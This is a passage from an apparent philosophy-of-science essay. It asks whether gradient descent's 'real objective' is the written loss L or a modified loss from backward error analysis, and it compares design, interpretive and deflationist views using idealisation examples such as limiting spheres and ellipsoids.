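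Taking more terms of a series doesn't always lead to a better idealisation, because there may be no system that the sequence approaches. Norton considers a sphere of growing radius r. The ratio of its surface area to its volume is 3/r, which approaches zero, but there is no infinitely large sphere with a ratio of zero, since every point in space is a finite distance from the centre. With a divergent modified equation, even the predictions don't approach a limit. Each truncation defines a flow, but the whole series doesn't define one until we add a rule such as Borel summation. For a parabola with hλ below 1, however, the truncated flows approach a definite system that matches every step of gradient descent.

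Even when a limiting system exists, it may lack the property we care about. If we stretch a sphere of radius 1 along one axis into a longer and longer ellipsoid, its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The limiting shape is an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2.

The drift that Arditi and colleagues observed seems to be a case of this kind. As the step size goes to zero, stochastic gradient descent approaches gradient flow on L over any fixed time. Smaller steps slow the drift along the curve of minima but, according to the formula for the added term, don't change where it leads. Gradient flow on L doesn't drift along the curve, so it is a poor guide to where training eventually ends, however small the steps are.

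The design view handles divergence better than the interpretive view. It needs the corrections only to describe the gap between training and gradient flow on L, and an approximation can do that without defining another system. Fraser (2017), in *The Real Problem with Perturbative Quantum Field Theory*, likewise treats physicists' series as approximations that don't specify an underlying model. The interpretive view needs a function that can be the goal of training. The first modified loss can fill that role, but the view's defenders can't claim that further terms lead towards the true objective, because those terms eventually make the predictions worse and usually don't come from a function.

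The interpretive view explains the drift better, because treating the added term as part of the goal explains where the drift ends, while calling it an imperfection in minimizing L does not.

### Many descriptions and no further fact

A deflationist can accept both results. We can use L to explain what different optimizers have in common, L with a penalty to predict which minimum training reaches, and the central flow to describe training when the parameters oscillate. None of these uses requires us to decide which description gives the real objective.

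Backward error analysis fits this attitude well because it was developed to show when a nearby problem is good enough. *Explanation and abstraction from a backward-error analytic perspective* (2018) argues that this analysis, together with a measure of how sensitive a problem is to small changes, gives an objective criterion for which models are as good as the exact one. Several models can meet such a criterion.

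The strongest reason to single out L is its causal role. Programmers can change L or h directly, which changes the modified loss, but they can't change the modified loss without changing L, h or the update rule. A deflationist can accept this as a fact about how the code works and still hold that calling L "the objective" adds no information about training. Deflationists and defenders of the design view then disagree mostly about the word "objective".

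The disagreement with the interpretive view matters more, because a deflationist does not accept that a function is what training is really optimizing just because it predicts well. Wang, Vaysse and colleagues concluded that different ways of sampling a graph solve different learning problems. A deflationist can take this to mean only that the sampling methods tend to produce different networks, which we can check by training networks with each method.
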